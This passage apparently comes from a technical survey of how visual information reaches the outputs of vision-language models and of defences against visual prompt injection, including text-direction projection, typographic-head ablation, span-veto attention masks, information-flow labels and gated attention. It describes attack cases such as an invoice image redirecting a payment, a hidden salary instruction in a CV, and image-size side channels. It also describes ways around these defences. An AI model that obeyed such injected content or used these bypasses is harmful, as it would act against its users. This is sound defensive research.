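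Prompt tokens can carry information about an image even when the prompt's words don't refer to its content. In *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), the prompt was "describe the image". The researchers blocked the reply's tokens from direct access to the image in InternVL2-76B, so that visual information could reach them only through the prompt. The model still named many of the main objects in 80 photographs. Measured against the objects in its normal descriptions, its F1 score was 0.4. F1 combines the share of those objects that the model named with the share of the objects it named that were in the normal descriptions. When the researchers instead blocked the prompt's access to the image, the score was zero, although the reply still had direct access. In the examples they print, the model replied that it could not describe images.

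A defence that deletes the image tokens after the model has read the prompt would remove a lot of detail but not all of the picture's influence. Kaduri and colleagues kept only the stored states of the prompt and the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention, then asked new yes/no questions. Accuracy averaged 81.5%, against 84.8% with the full image. With the prompt's states alone, it was 61.0%, where random guessing would give 50%.

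Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the route also varies with the task. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting information by replacing the states of the question's words with states from a run on a different picture. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, 97% of its answers followed the image tokens, but 91% followed the replaced word states when it had to describe the relation between two objects. The model therefore normally draws directly on the image tokens to name objects.

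Blocking that direct route raised the model's accuracy at naming objects by 1.4 percentage points, because the model switched to the copy in the question's words. That copy is surprisingly complete. When the researchers replaced the picture with random noise but kept the words' states from the original run, the model still answered at least 82% of the questions correctly on every task. Like the later entry points of Qwen3-VL-32B, this spare route matters mainly when the usual one is blocked.

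The prompt and the picture can change the route too. When the prompt listed the permitted answers, the model relied more on the route through the words to name objects. In questions about an object's position, the model read the image directly for simple coloured shapes but went through the words for photographs. An attacker who supplies the picture may therefore have some influence over the route, although Salazar and colleagues did not test attacks.

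Closing the route into the question's words lowered accuracy on spatial relations in photographs by 34.9 points but on object naming by only 2.7. These blocks did not cover the special tokens that structure the prompt, so image information could still pass through those tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information flows directly only to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A mask that covered only the user's words would therefore miss both.

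### How a safety verdict reaches the answer

Most of these experiments used harmless questions about objects. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced safety judgements, which are closer to what a check would have to decide. They paired pictures that differed only in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in one of them. The model received each picture with the same request, for example "Can I cross now?", and had to answer whether the combination was safe. The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for the two pictures, then blocked certain reads and recorded how much of the gap remained.

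They repeated the experiment on two newer open-weight models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. Each block covered four neighbouring layers out of 30 in Gemma 4 and six out of 52 in Muse Glimmer. The table gives the share of the gap that remained when each block was applied at the layers where it had the greatest effect.

| Blocked reads | Gemma 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Final token reading the image | at least 92% | at least 88% |
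| Text after the image reading the image | 37% | 29% |
| Final token reading the text after the image | 33% | 38% |

The figures come from only 22 pairs for Gemma 4 and 30 for Muse Glimmer, because the analysis needed pairs that the model judged correctly. They still match the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in much older models. Information passes from the image to the text after it in the middle layers, and then from that text to the final token.

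The same study found many cases where the relay failed. Gemma 4 judged 32 of the 60 unsafe pictures to be safe. In 25 of those cases, it correctly answered a separate question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. Muse Glimmer did the same in 22 of its 24 errors. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for the cause in three other models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. When these models missed a hazard that they could recognise, the vectors at the edited region had changed as much as in the cases they judged correctly, but the vectors of the text after the image had moved only 9 to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in those cases. When the team strengthened this text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe", the models caught 32 of the 59 hazards they had missed.

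A check of only the text positions would probably have missed most of these hazards, because little evidence of them had reached those positions. A check of the image positions would have had the evidence but not the request, and in these pairs the picture and the request were dangerous only in combination.

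## Pathways that read text in images

A gate could inspect only part of what a picture contributes. The attack in *Repeat-After-Me* depended on a line of visible text, so it would fail on a model that couldn't read the line. If a VLM turned pictures of words into usable text at one identifiable place, a designer could block the text there without affecting the rest of the model's vision. Such a gate would select information by its content, whereas the end-of-image token is a position. Researchers have looked for such a place in the language model's residual stream, in its attention heads and in the vision encoder.

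### Projecting out the text directions

Steinberg and Gal started from EgoTextVQA, a set of first-person photographs that contain signs, labels or screens. They made a copy of each photograph with the text painted out, ran the model on both versions and subtracted the residual-stream vectors at each layer:

Δh = h(original) − h(painted out)

They then applied principal component analysis to the differences from 315 photographs. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most (pc₁), then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation (pc₂), and so on. Finally, they removed the first N directions from the stream while the model answered questions about other photographs:

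h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

Each pcᵢ has length one, so h · pcᵢ measures how far h extends in that direction. For example, in two dimensions, projecting the direction (1, 0) out of h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The first coordinate becomes zero whatever its original value, so no information can pass that layer along that direction.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component at layer 17 held 72.9% of the variance. In a layer-by-layer comparison, removing components at layer 18 had the largest effect, lowering reading accuracy on EgoTextVQA by 69.6 percentage points. As a control, the researchers painted over regions without text. The first component then held only 12.3% of the variance, and reading accuracy fell by 0.1 points, so the method finds traces of text, not just of the painting. However, the first component's large share of the variance doesn't show that it holds most of the information about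 the text. One direction supplies one number per position, which probably reflects whether text is present more than which words it contains.

The same directions also lowered reading accuracy on two other datasets, by 30.8 points on OCRBench, a broad test of text recognition, and by 22.0 on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. But the most sensitive of the model's 36 layers was layer 18 on EgoTextVQA, 30 on OCRBench and 4 on InfoVQA, so Steinberg and Gal describe depth bands instead of single layers. For text in everyday scenes, the band is around the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B and within the first quarter of Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. They suggest that Qwen3-VL reads later because its image features arrive at several layers. A screenshot resembles an infographic more than a street sign, so a check placed in the band for street signs may be at the wrong depth for an agent that reads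 screenshots.

The researchers also measured what else the models lost. The table shows some of their results; the last three columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model and layers | Components removed | Fall in reading accuracy (points) | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, intact | 0 | – | 91.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Layers 16–20 | 1 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
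| Layers 16–20 | 3 | 76.3 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Layers 17–19 | 5 | 56.2 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, intact | 0 | – | 78.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| Layers 19–22 | 5 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

Counting improved by up to 6.9 points in Qwen3-VL-4B, perhaps because removing text information left more room in the stream for other visual information. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for removing five components at layer 19, 4.8 points in one place and 0.2 in another. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, removing five components at layers 17 to 19 lowered accuracy on general questions by 14 points.

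It is also odd that removing three components from layers 16 to 20 hurt reading less than removing one, since taking away more information about text shouldn't help a model read. Part of the 86.1-point fall therefore probably comes from general disruption.

InternVL scored worse on every measure when Steinberg and Gal removed a single component at layer 2. They conclude that its early layers entangle reading with other visual processing. The last row of the table complicates this explanation, because removing components from the later layers, which they treated as a control, lowered reading accuracy even more and hardly affected the other scores. If that figure is right, a designer could suppress reading in InternVL with little effect on its other abilities by intervening much later in the network than the proposed bottleneck.

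Steinberg and Gal projected the directions out of the streams at every position, including text positions. Every path from the image to the reply crosses the full set of streams after a given layer, so no path can avoid the projection by going through a different position. Words can still pass through the remaining directions, however. Qwen3-VL-4B's stream has 2,560 dimensions, so removing five leaves 2,555. With five components removed at the most sensitive layer, the model still read about 20% of the text correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose stream is wider, read 42.3% correctly, down from 92.0%.

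### Attention heads that copy text

Switching off attention heads has given weaker results in general-purpose models. Steinberg and Gal ranked the 720 heads they counted in Qwen3-VL-4B by how much more attention each gave to text than to background, then switched off the 93 that favoured text. Reading accuracy fell by only 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 points when 93 random heads were switched off.

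In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter criterion. They hid a passkey in pages of text rendered as images and looked for heads that attended most strongly to the exact patches showing the characters the model was writing. Masking the top 20 of these heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads lowered it only to 75.1. These heads clearly matter, but the model kept most of its reading ability without them.

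A few heads can matter far more in a model specialised for transcription. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, switched off the heads that GLM-OCR uses to transcribe tables. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.903, compared with 0.032 when they switched off random heads in the same layers. This is a strong learned bottleneck, but similar heads in general-purpose models also have other functions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 text-reading heads, depending on the type of content, were also among the top 20 heads for copying words from an ordinary text prompt. Switching off the text-reading heads lowered the model's recall in a text-only retrieval test from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40. An agent without these heads might ignore an attacker's text in an image but also fail to copy an address that the user had typed.

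Baek and colleagues had concluded that the two groups of heads are distinct. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 35% of the heads that belonged to at least one group belonged to both. By the same measure, the overlaps that Huangfu and colleagues found in the 2-billion-parameter model were between 48% and 74%. The studies used different tasks and selection rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Model size may also matter, since masking text-reading heads in the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on one set of text-only questions by only 1.2 points, from 58.0 to 56.8.

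In a further experiment, Huangfu and colleagues made 184 pairs of text images that differed in a single character. They kept these heads' attention weights fixed but replaced the values at that character with those from the other image. The scores shifted towards the other character in every pair, but the model's answer didn't change. The original character's identity must also have reached the output another way, so a check on these heads alone would not control what the model reads.

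### Typographic heads in the vision encoder

A designer could instead try to stop the text before it reaches the language model. The best-studied vision encoders for this purpose are those of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of possible objects. A word written in the photograph can override what it shows, which researchers call a typographic attack. For example, CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written across it. CLIP's encoder has a class token that collects information from the image patches through attention, and the classifier uses only this token.

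*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) ranked the encoder's attention heads by the share of the class token's attention that went to text. It then worked down the ranking and switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, stopping before accuracy on normal pictures fell by a full point. Switching off a head set its contribution to the class token to zero but left its contributions to the patches in place. The procedure selected between 8 and 29 heads in each of five CLIP models. On ImageNet photographs with a false label written on them, accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points, reaching 68.76% in the model that gained most. On a small set of photographs with false labels on sticky notes, it rose by up to 31.11 points.

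Attention alone can mislead this search, because a head may attend to text without passing on anything about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore also took into account what each patch contributes. They drew random directions u in the space of a head's output. For each one, they calculated how the output along u, called F, would change if the class token's attention score sⱼ for patch j rose slightly:

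∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ · u − F)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is the patch's value vector. A patch scores highly only if the class token attends to it and it pushes the output along u more than the weighted average does. The method switches off heads in which text patches score unusually high compared with the rest of the image. Finding these heads takes less than a minute per model.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaces the random directions with features learned separately for each head. It also adds a gated version, which suppresses a head only when its output is much stronger than it usually is for pictures without text. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. The attacked pictures come from RTA-100, a set of 1,000. Hufe and colleagues used a slightly different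 test setup.

| Defence | Attacked pictures | Normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Towards Robustness* | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Label-Free Localization*, always on | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| The same, gated | 69.4% | 81.2% |

On the photographs with sticky notes, *Label-Free Localization* raised one model's accuracy by 46.9 points. It selected heads by a different score, which needs no artificial text, and lowered the largest model's accuracy on normal pictures by 3.3 points. Gating reduced this loss to 0.4 points. None of the methods stops the attack completely. In *Towards Robustness*, models with the heads switched off still chose the false word for 7 to 31% of attacked pictures, depending on the model and dataset.

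In complete VLMs, the benefit nearly disappears. *Towards Robustness* reports average gains of between 0.01 and 1.73 points across seven models. In the later study, Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers on the easiest attacked set rose from 2,349 to 2,416 out of 3,166, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 2,022 to 2,019. Liu and colleagues also switched off the same number of random heads in Gemma-3-12B. This worked about as well as switching off the selected heads on the easy and medium sets, and gave only 28 fewer correct answers on the hardest.

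Structural cuts can explain the difference between CLIP and VLMs. CLIP's classifier uses only the class token, so that single vector is a cut, and protecting it protects the result. A VLM usually receives the patch vectors too, and Hufe and colleagues warn that text can reach the language model through them. In their VLM tests, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero at every patch. But the vector for a patch that shows letters probably still carries the letters' shapes, which the language model can read with its own heads.

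### What a text gate would miss

None of these defences has been tested against an attacker who knows about it and adapts to it. Steinberg and Gal tested only ordinary reading, although they propose their method as a basis for defending against visual prompt injection. *Towards Robustness* used fixed sets of attacked pictures. Hufe and colleagues call an adaptive test "not feasible" because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text, but the search in *Repeat-After-Me* optimised written text without gradients.

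*Label-Free Localization* is more explicit about the gap and lists warped letters, handwriting and very low contrast as plausible ways around its defence. It also found that, in the smallest CLIP model, scrambled characters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words. Those heads therefore seem to respond to the appearance of print regardless of its meaning, so an attacker would gain little from changing the words but might gain a lot from changing their appearance.

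A gate for text also leaves other attacks possible. The optimised patches in *AgentHijack* may not use the directions and heads that carry ordinary writing. A deceptive button can mislead a model through its colour, position or icon. None of the studies of text directions or typographic heads tested either kind of attack.

Even a perfect text gate would stop screen-using agents from reading text they need, such as menus, button labels and invoice totals, because suppressing the pathway blocks this text along with the attacker's. Dyslexify lowered accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8.6 to 30.5 points. *Label-Free Localization* does not measure this loss.

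The approach is better suited to tasks where text in the image has no legitimate role. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. False labels written on the images lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Their method, Dyslexify, switches off the typographic heads, which restored accuracy to 81.4%. On everyday photographs, however, a simpler method that finds the text with a separate detector and blurs it worked better than Dyslexify in all five CLIP models. In one of them, accuracy on attacked images was 79.56% with blurring and 68.76% with Dyslexify.

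## Blocking the flow exactly with attention masks

A text gate can't separate the attacker's line from the invoice total, because both are text in the same picture. A blunter method cuts the whole picture off from the rest of the sequence, whatever it contains. Researchers use this method, called attention knockout, to find out what a model loses when the connection is cut. Russinovich adapted it into a safeguard for text, called the span veto, and proved what it guarantees.

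### The span veto

The serving software marks a span of the input, such as a retrieved web page, and adds one condition to the attention mask. In every layer and every head, a position outside the span cannot read a position inside it. If S is the set of marked positions, the condition is:

sᵢⱼ = −∞ whenever i is outside S and j is inside S

All other scores stay the same. As with the causal mask, the forbidden reads get a weight of exactly zero, and the span's keys can't shift the remaining weights. Positions inside the span still attend to one another and to the text before them, but nothing outside the span uses the results. When an input contains no marked span, the model computes exactly what it would without the veto.

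Russinovich states the guarantee as a form of noninterference. Fix the span's position and its length in tokens, then replace its content with anything else of the same length. Every activation outside the span stays the same, provided that two conditions hold:

- The software blocks every channel from the span to outside positions, in every layer.
- The computation is deterministic, and its result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch.

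The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, each position's stream holds only its own token's vector, so the streams outside the span don't depend on the span's content. If this is true after one layer, it is also true after the next. An outside position computes its query from its own stream, reads keys and values only from outside positions, and applies the feed-forward network to the result. None of these inputs depends on the span's content, so the new stream doesn't either. The proposition fixes the span's location and length because the position codes and the mask's shape depend on them.

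The argument does not depend on the weights, so it holds for any trained model and any content, including attacker-optimised content, a generality that no ablation can establish. The argument also covers relays, since a chain of reads has to leave the span at some point and the mask blocks that first step.

The second condition is about rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server may change the order when the batch changes. If it does, the span's content still has no effect in exact arithmetic, but a test can no longer distinguish a small leak from rounding noise.

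An earlier design gave a comparable guarantee for training data, whereas the span veto covers the model's current input. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate module, or expert, on the data of each security domain. When a user sends a request, the model activates only experts from domains the user may access. This added at most 1.9% to the running time when the experts ran in parallel.

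### Ten models and four tests

Russinovich applied the veto to ten language models, from Falcon-H1 with 0.5 billion parameters to gpt-oss with 120 billion, and ran four tests on each:

1. Replace the span's content with other content of the same length and check that every activation outside the span is identical to the last bit.
2. Check that the attention from outside positions to the span is exactly zero.
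3. Run a document without a marked span and check that the veto changes nothing.
4. State facts only inside the span and ask about them. The unmodified model answered all eight questions correctly, and the model with the veto answered none.

All ten models passed. The first test is the most demanding, because a single differing bit reveals either a leak or a broken condition. It can cover only a sample of replacements, but the proof covers the rest if its conditions hold.

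Five of the models contain recurrent layers, and an attention mask doesn't cover the memory in those layers. Russinovich solves this with a second pass that recomputes the memory as if the span's inputs were absent and gives the result to the positions outside the span. In the Gated DeltaNet layers described earlier, this roughly means skipping the updates that the span's tokens would have made to the matrix M.

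The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, needed another change. Its router normally sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The activations matched exactly only when the software ran all the experts for every token. This is probably because routing groups tokens by expert, so new content in the span changes the groups and therefore the order of rounding. Running every expert gives up the computation that routing is meant to save.

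Russinovich adds three rules for using the veto in a real service. First, the server must compute its cache of keys and values under the same mask, or keep separate caches for groups with different permissions. If it computed the cache while the span was visible, the entries for positions after the span already contain information from it, and masking the span later doesn't remove that information. Second, an attacker must not be able to type the marker that ends the span, so the software should escape such markers or generate random ones for each request. Third, the service must use the mask itself, never a model trained to ignore marked text, because training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

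### From marked text to images

Russinovich tested only text, so the extension to images is derived from the proposition, not measured. Images are easier in one respect, because the serving software can identify which positions hold the image and doesn't have to infer what is untrusted. The attacker also can't end the untrusted span early, since a picture of an end marker only produces more image tokens.

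The proof must also cover image features that enter at layers above the input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes such features, but they are added at image positions, which lie inside the span, so the induction still works. Flamingo's separate cross-attention layers are another channel, which the software would also have to block. The end-of-image token can stay outside the span because it starts as a fixed vector from the vocabulary and carries no information about the image if it can't attend to it.

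Masking image positions in a working VLM is practical. To improve perception, *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) uses the causal mask to stop text tokens from attending to selected image tokens, which requires one additional decoding pass. Text tokens can still attend to the other image tokens, so the method does not provide noninterference.

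The picture's size can still get through the mask. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the number of image tokens has varied with image size in every Qwen model since Qwen2-VL. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for Qwen2.5-VL as height times width divided by 784, so a picture of 896 by 896 pixels and one of 1,792 by 448 both take 1,024 tokens. The model can still distinguish them by the position of the text that follows. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that image tokens carry a row and a column number, and that the text after the image continues from the highest number so far. The square picture is a grid of 32 by 32 tokens and the wide one a grid of 64 by 16, so the text resumes about 32 positions later after the square picture and 64 after the wide one. Attention scores depend on the distance between positions, so the scores between the user's words after the image and the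 system prompt before it differ for the two pictures.

If the longer side can take 64 values, it carries at most 6 bits. That is more than the 4 bits needed to choose among 16 tools, although the attacker would have to find a size that happens to affect the model's choice. Resizing every picture to one fixed shape closes this channel, and LLaVA-1.5 already resizes to 336 by 336 pixels. The problem is smaller for screenshots because the agent's own software usually sets their size.

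The veto doesn't protect the privacy of the user's pictures, which can leak in two other ways. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, measured how long VLMs took to process images on an ordinary computer. Square images took about 2.3 times as long as rectangular ones, and timing alone distinguished the two shapes with 100% accuracy. Another program on the same machine could measure this time without special privileges. The image's keys and values also remain in the server's cache. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) warns that in models without a separate vision encoder, this cached data can reveal the text of a page.

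Measured against Anderson's three requirements, a veto on images does well, with some dependence on the software around it:

| Requirement | How the image veto meets it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The mask applies in every layer and head | A channel the engineer overlooked, or a cache computed while the image was visible |
| Tamper-proof | The software derives the mask from positions, which the pixels can't change | Control of the serving software; control of the image's size also gives limited influence |
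| Verifiable | It is a single condition, and the proof doesn't depend on the weights | Errors in the attention code and numerical libraries, which are far larger than the condition |

The mask lists only what to block, so a model update that adds a new channel would open a path without producing an error. The engineer therefore has to repeat the four tests after each update.

### The price of an exact block

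If the veto stops an invoice from influencing an agent, the agent can't read the invoice's total either. Russinovich says that blocked content is unusable, and that deleting it is simpler if one trusted component can do so before the model runs. The veto is useful when the original document has to stay intact or when some requests may use the content and others may not. A full veto doesn't suit an agent that operates a screen, because the agent has to use its screenshots.

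The model may also guess at what it can't see. In one test, Russinovich hid a block of code containing a security flaw in each of 18 files and asked two models to review them. With the veto on, the models still reported a flaw in 28 to 44% of the files, compared with 17% when the block was harmless and visible. In some reviews the models said the function was incomplete, and in others they guessed at a flaw from the visible code. These reports didn't depend on the hidden code, so they are consistent with noninterference. Similarly, an agent that can't see the invoice might invent a total.

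An obvious compromise is to let one step see the image and hide it from a later step. Suppose the user asks an agent to process an invoice:

1. The model reads the image and writes a description: "Total: $420. Send payment to the new account, 7731."
2. The model chooses a tool. The mask now stops the tool-choosing tokens from reading any image position.

The second step reads the description but not the image, and the attacker may have supplied the account number. The proof fails here because its induction starts from the assumption that, before the first layer, nothing outside the span depends on the image. The description violates this assumption because the model chose its words after reading the image. With a patch like those in *AgentHijack*, the attacker could dictate the description word for word.

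The description carries the image's influence both in its words and in the internal states that the model computed at their positions while attending to the image. Recomputing those states with the image masked removes the image's direct effect on them, but the words still depend on the image.

A new token must therefore be labelled untrusted if any position it can read is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to whole messages. A model's response takes the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can track labels precisely through a language model. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule even to a model that has no tools, so that an attacker can't use that model to "launder" untrusted content into a trusted value.

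With this rule, the description of the invoice is untrusted, and so is any tool choice made with access to it. Under one of Costa and colleagues' example policies, the software would block the payment, because it refuses a consequential tool call unless both the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. The designer could instead hide the description from the tool-choosing step, but its length would still leak, because the image influences the length and a longer description moves the later tokens to higher positions. Some designs with two models avoid this by choosing the tool before the model processes the image, but this rules out tasks in which the right tool depends on what the image shows.

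In a long task, every piece of data soon ends up with every label, so the labels stop being informative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. A screen agent would reach that point almost immediately, since it sees a screenshot before its first click and everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so that the new response can carry a more permissive label. However, the selection may itself depend on the untrusted messages, so they could still influence the response by affecting which messages are kept.

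Costa and colleagues also decided against full noninterference for agents, noting that it would essentially ban any tool call that may write public data after one that may read secrets. They settled for a weaker property that covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. How much visual influence a designer should allow, and in what form, is a separate question from how to block it.

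### A mask that contradicts its theorem

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification, a mask based on degrees of trust. In one example, the system prompt has a trust level of 100, the user's message 80 and a web page 20. A cryptographic signature ties each token to its trust level and position, so the software can detect if an attacker relabels a token. The paper claims to prove that low-trust tokens cannot influence high-trust ones, but this holds only if the mask does what the proof requires.

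As printed, the mask sets a score to minus infinity when a position attends to one with higher trust. This stops the web page from reading the system prompt, but it still lets positions attend to ones with lower trust. The theorem is that the state at a high-trust position doesn't depend on low-trust input, and its proof requires that attention to be zero.

Gupta also specifies that generated tokens take the lowest trust level that came before them. A reply written after the web page therefore has a trust level of 20. The table compares the two masks:

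| Reader | Position it reads | Printed mask | Mask the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page (20) | System prompt (100) | Blocked | Allowed |
| User's follow-up message (80) | Web page (20) | Allowed | Blocked |
| Reply (20) | System prompt (100) and user's request (80) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Reply (20) | Web page (20) | Allowed | Allowed |

The printed mask lets the reply attend to the attacker's page but not to the system prompt or the user's request. This is unlikely to be a slip in one formula, because the paper gives the condition twice in the same direction and later describes low-trust tokens losing access to high-trust context. That direction suits another of Gupta's goals, keeping high-trust secrets out of low-trust outputs.

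Reversing the condition would make the theorem correct, but it wouldn't protect the reply, as the last row shows. Russinovich likewise points out that the method lets generated text read untrusted text. The reversed mask would also add little for the system prompt, because the ordinary causal mask already stops the system prompt from reading the web page that comes after it. The reversed mask helps only when trusted text comes after untrusted text, as in a follow-up message.

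Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half against the undefended model. This result doesn't show which mask the code applied, and a finite set of failed attacks doesn't establish noninterference. The first of Russinovich's four tests would be more informative. An engineer could replace the web page with another of the same length and check whether the states of the follow-up message changed, as they would with the printed mask.

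### Weakening the flow or estimating it

Because an exact block makes content unusable, other researchers reduce the flow instead. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) let each attention head learn how strongly trusted text attends to untrusted text. They add log σ(g) to the untrusted token's attention score, where g is a learned number. This multiplies the token's weight before normalization by σ(g), which lies between 0 and 1, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. If σ(g) is 0.1, an attacker can restore the original weight by raising the token's score by 2.3, because e²·³ is about 10.

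The gates still work much better than no defence. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker model to rewrite injected instructions, using only the target's responses. The most successful version succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 10% of the time against the same model with gates. With gates, attackers who could use the model's weights needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half of the cases. The method also treats the model's own output as trusted, so if a designer applied it to images in the same way, the model's description of an untrusted picture would become trusted text.

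*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) uses gradients to find the few image tokens that most affect the model's internal state, and masks only those. This lowered the success rates of optimised images while preserving performance on harmless tasks. But the choice of tokens is an estimate, the model can still see the unmasked tokens, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure the flow without blocking it. They argue that zero flow is too strict a standard for agents, since any token may weakly affect any later one. Their method asks how much the next output token would reveal about small random changes to the vectors of an input span. If the changes have variance τ in every direction, the estimate is:

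GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

I is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly a small change in each direction shifts the next-token probabilities. Calculating M exactly would take thousands of backward passes through the model, so the researchers estimate the result from a small number of random directions.

The true flow is provably at most GIF + o(τ), where o(τ) shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero, if the model behaves almost linearly near the given input, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the change. The mathematics was checked with the proof assistant Lean 4. That check didn't establish that a deployed model meets this condition, and it assumed the accuracy of the random estimate.

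The bound covers only small changes, but an attacker can replace the whole span. In a toy model with internal state h(u) = u² and input u = 0, the slope at the input is zero, so M and the estimate are also zero, and the assumption holds. But if the attacker replaces 0 with 10, the state becomes 100. A different picture could therefore still have an effect even when the GIF value is low.

The measure is more useful for finding the source of an action that has already raised suspicion. Štorek and colleagues scored agent runs on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo by how many of the 50 most influential input tokens belonged to the attacker's text. They located that text using the benchmark's records, which a real defender wouldn't have. About 91% of the time, averaged over six models, a run in which the attack succeeded scored higher than one in which it failed. A method based on attention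 weights achieved 84%.

In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. Of the flow into the agent's recommendation, GIF attributed 82 bits to that instruction and 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria. A span veto on the CV would have blocked the instruction, but also the applicant's experience, which the agent needed to assess.

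## Deciding which visual influence to allow

A gate would need a rule about what untrusted content may influence in order to stop the hidden instruction in the CV but keep the applicant's experience. A gate for images needs such a rule too. Similarly, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) write in *KAIROS* that isolating an agent gives the operator a place to stop its actions but doesn't determine which ones to stop.

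### Three rules and three pictures

A designer could choose among three rules:

- No reading: nothing outside the image may depend on it. The span veto enforces this rule.
- Inform only: the image may supply facts, but the user's request decides what the agent does.
- Authorship: the image may also give orders if the user made it.

Three images show how the rules differ. The first is a user's photo of a handwritten to-do list, which the user asks the agent to carry out. The second is a shop page with a button marked "click to continue", which the agent reaches while buying shoes for the user. The third is a blank white image attached to a request that doesn't mention it.

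| Rule | To-do list | Shop page | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | The agent can't do the task | The agent can't find the button | The image must have no effect |
| Inform only | Unclear, because the facts in the image are orders | The agent may click if this serves the purchase | No verdict, because the image holds neither facts nor orders |
| Authorship | The agent may act if the user wrote every line | The shop made the page, so it may only inform | No verdict |

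*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for text-based agents built around the inform-only rule. The defence does not cover the to-do list. If a user asks an agent to complete the list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can make the agent do anything by adding an item. The defence does cover partial delegation. For example, a user might ask the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's author may then determine which of the two receives the email, but an email to Carol counts as an attack.

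The authorship rule handles the list better if the software can determine who wrote it. An upload record can show that the user took the photograph, but a flatmate may have added a line to the paper. Even if the user wrote every line, they may not be giving permission to act on it, since they may have photographed an old list only to ask which items are still open.

On the shop page, authorship doesn't separate good influence from bad, because the user created none of the content. *MIRAGE* (2026) considers a merchant or advertiser who steers a web agent. In its example, the user asks the agent to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, and an advertiser uses an ad to try to make the agent click "See All Where To Watch" instead. Like "click to continue", this is an ordinary button label, and only the user's request shows that clicking it is wrong.

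In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) label on-screen text by whether it conflicts with the instruction. Their benchmark has 9,954 pairs of an instruction and a screenshot, and the model has to judge whether the two conflict. In one test they replace the instruction with one that endorses the on-screen command, which should reverse the verdict. Whether to allow the text therefore depends on both the image and the request, so a gate that acts before the question is available can't decide on its own. The benchmark also shows that a model can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Two of the six models tested had almost the same average precision, but one was nine times as likely as the other to both detect an attack and point to the text responsible.

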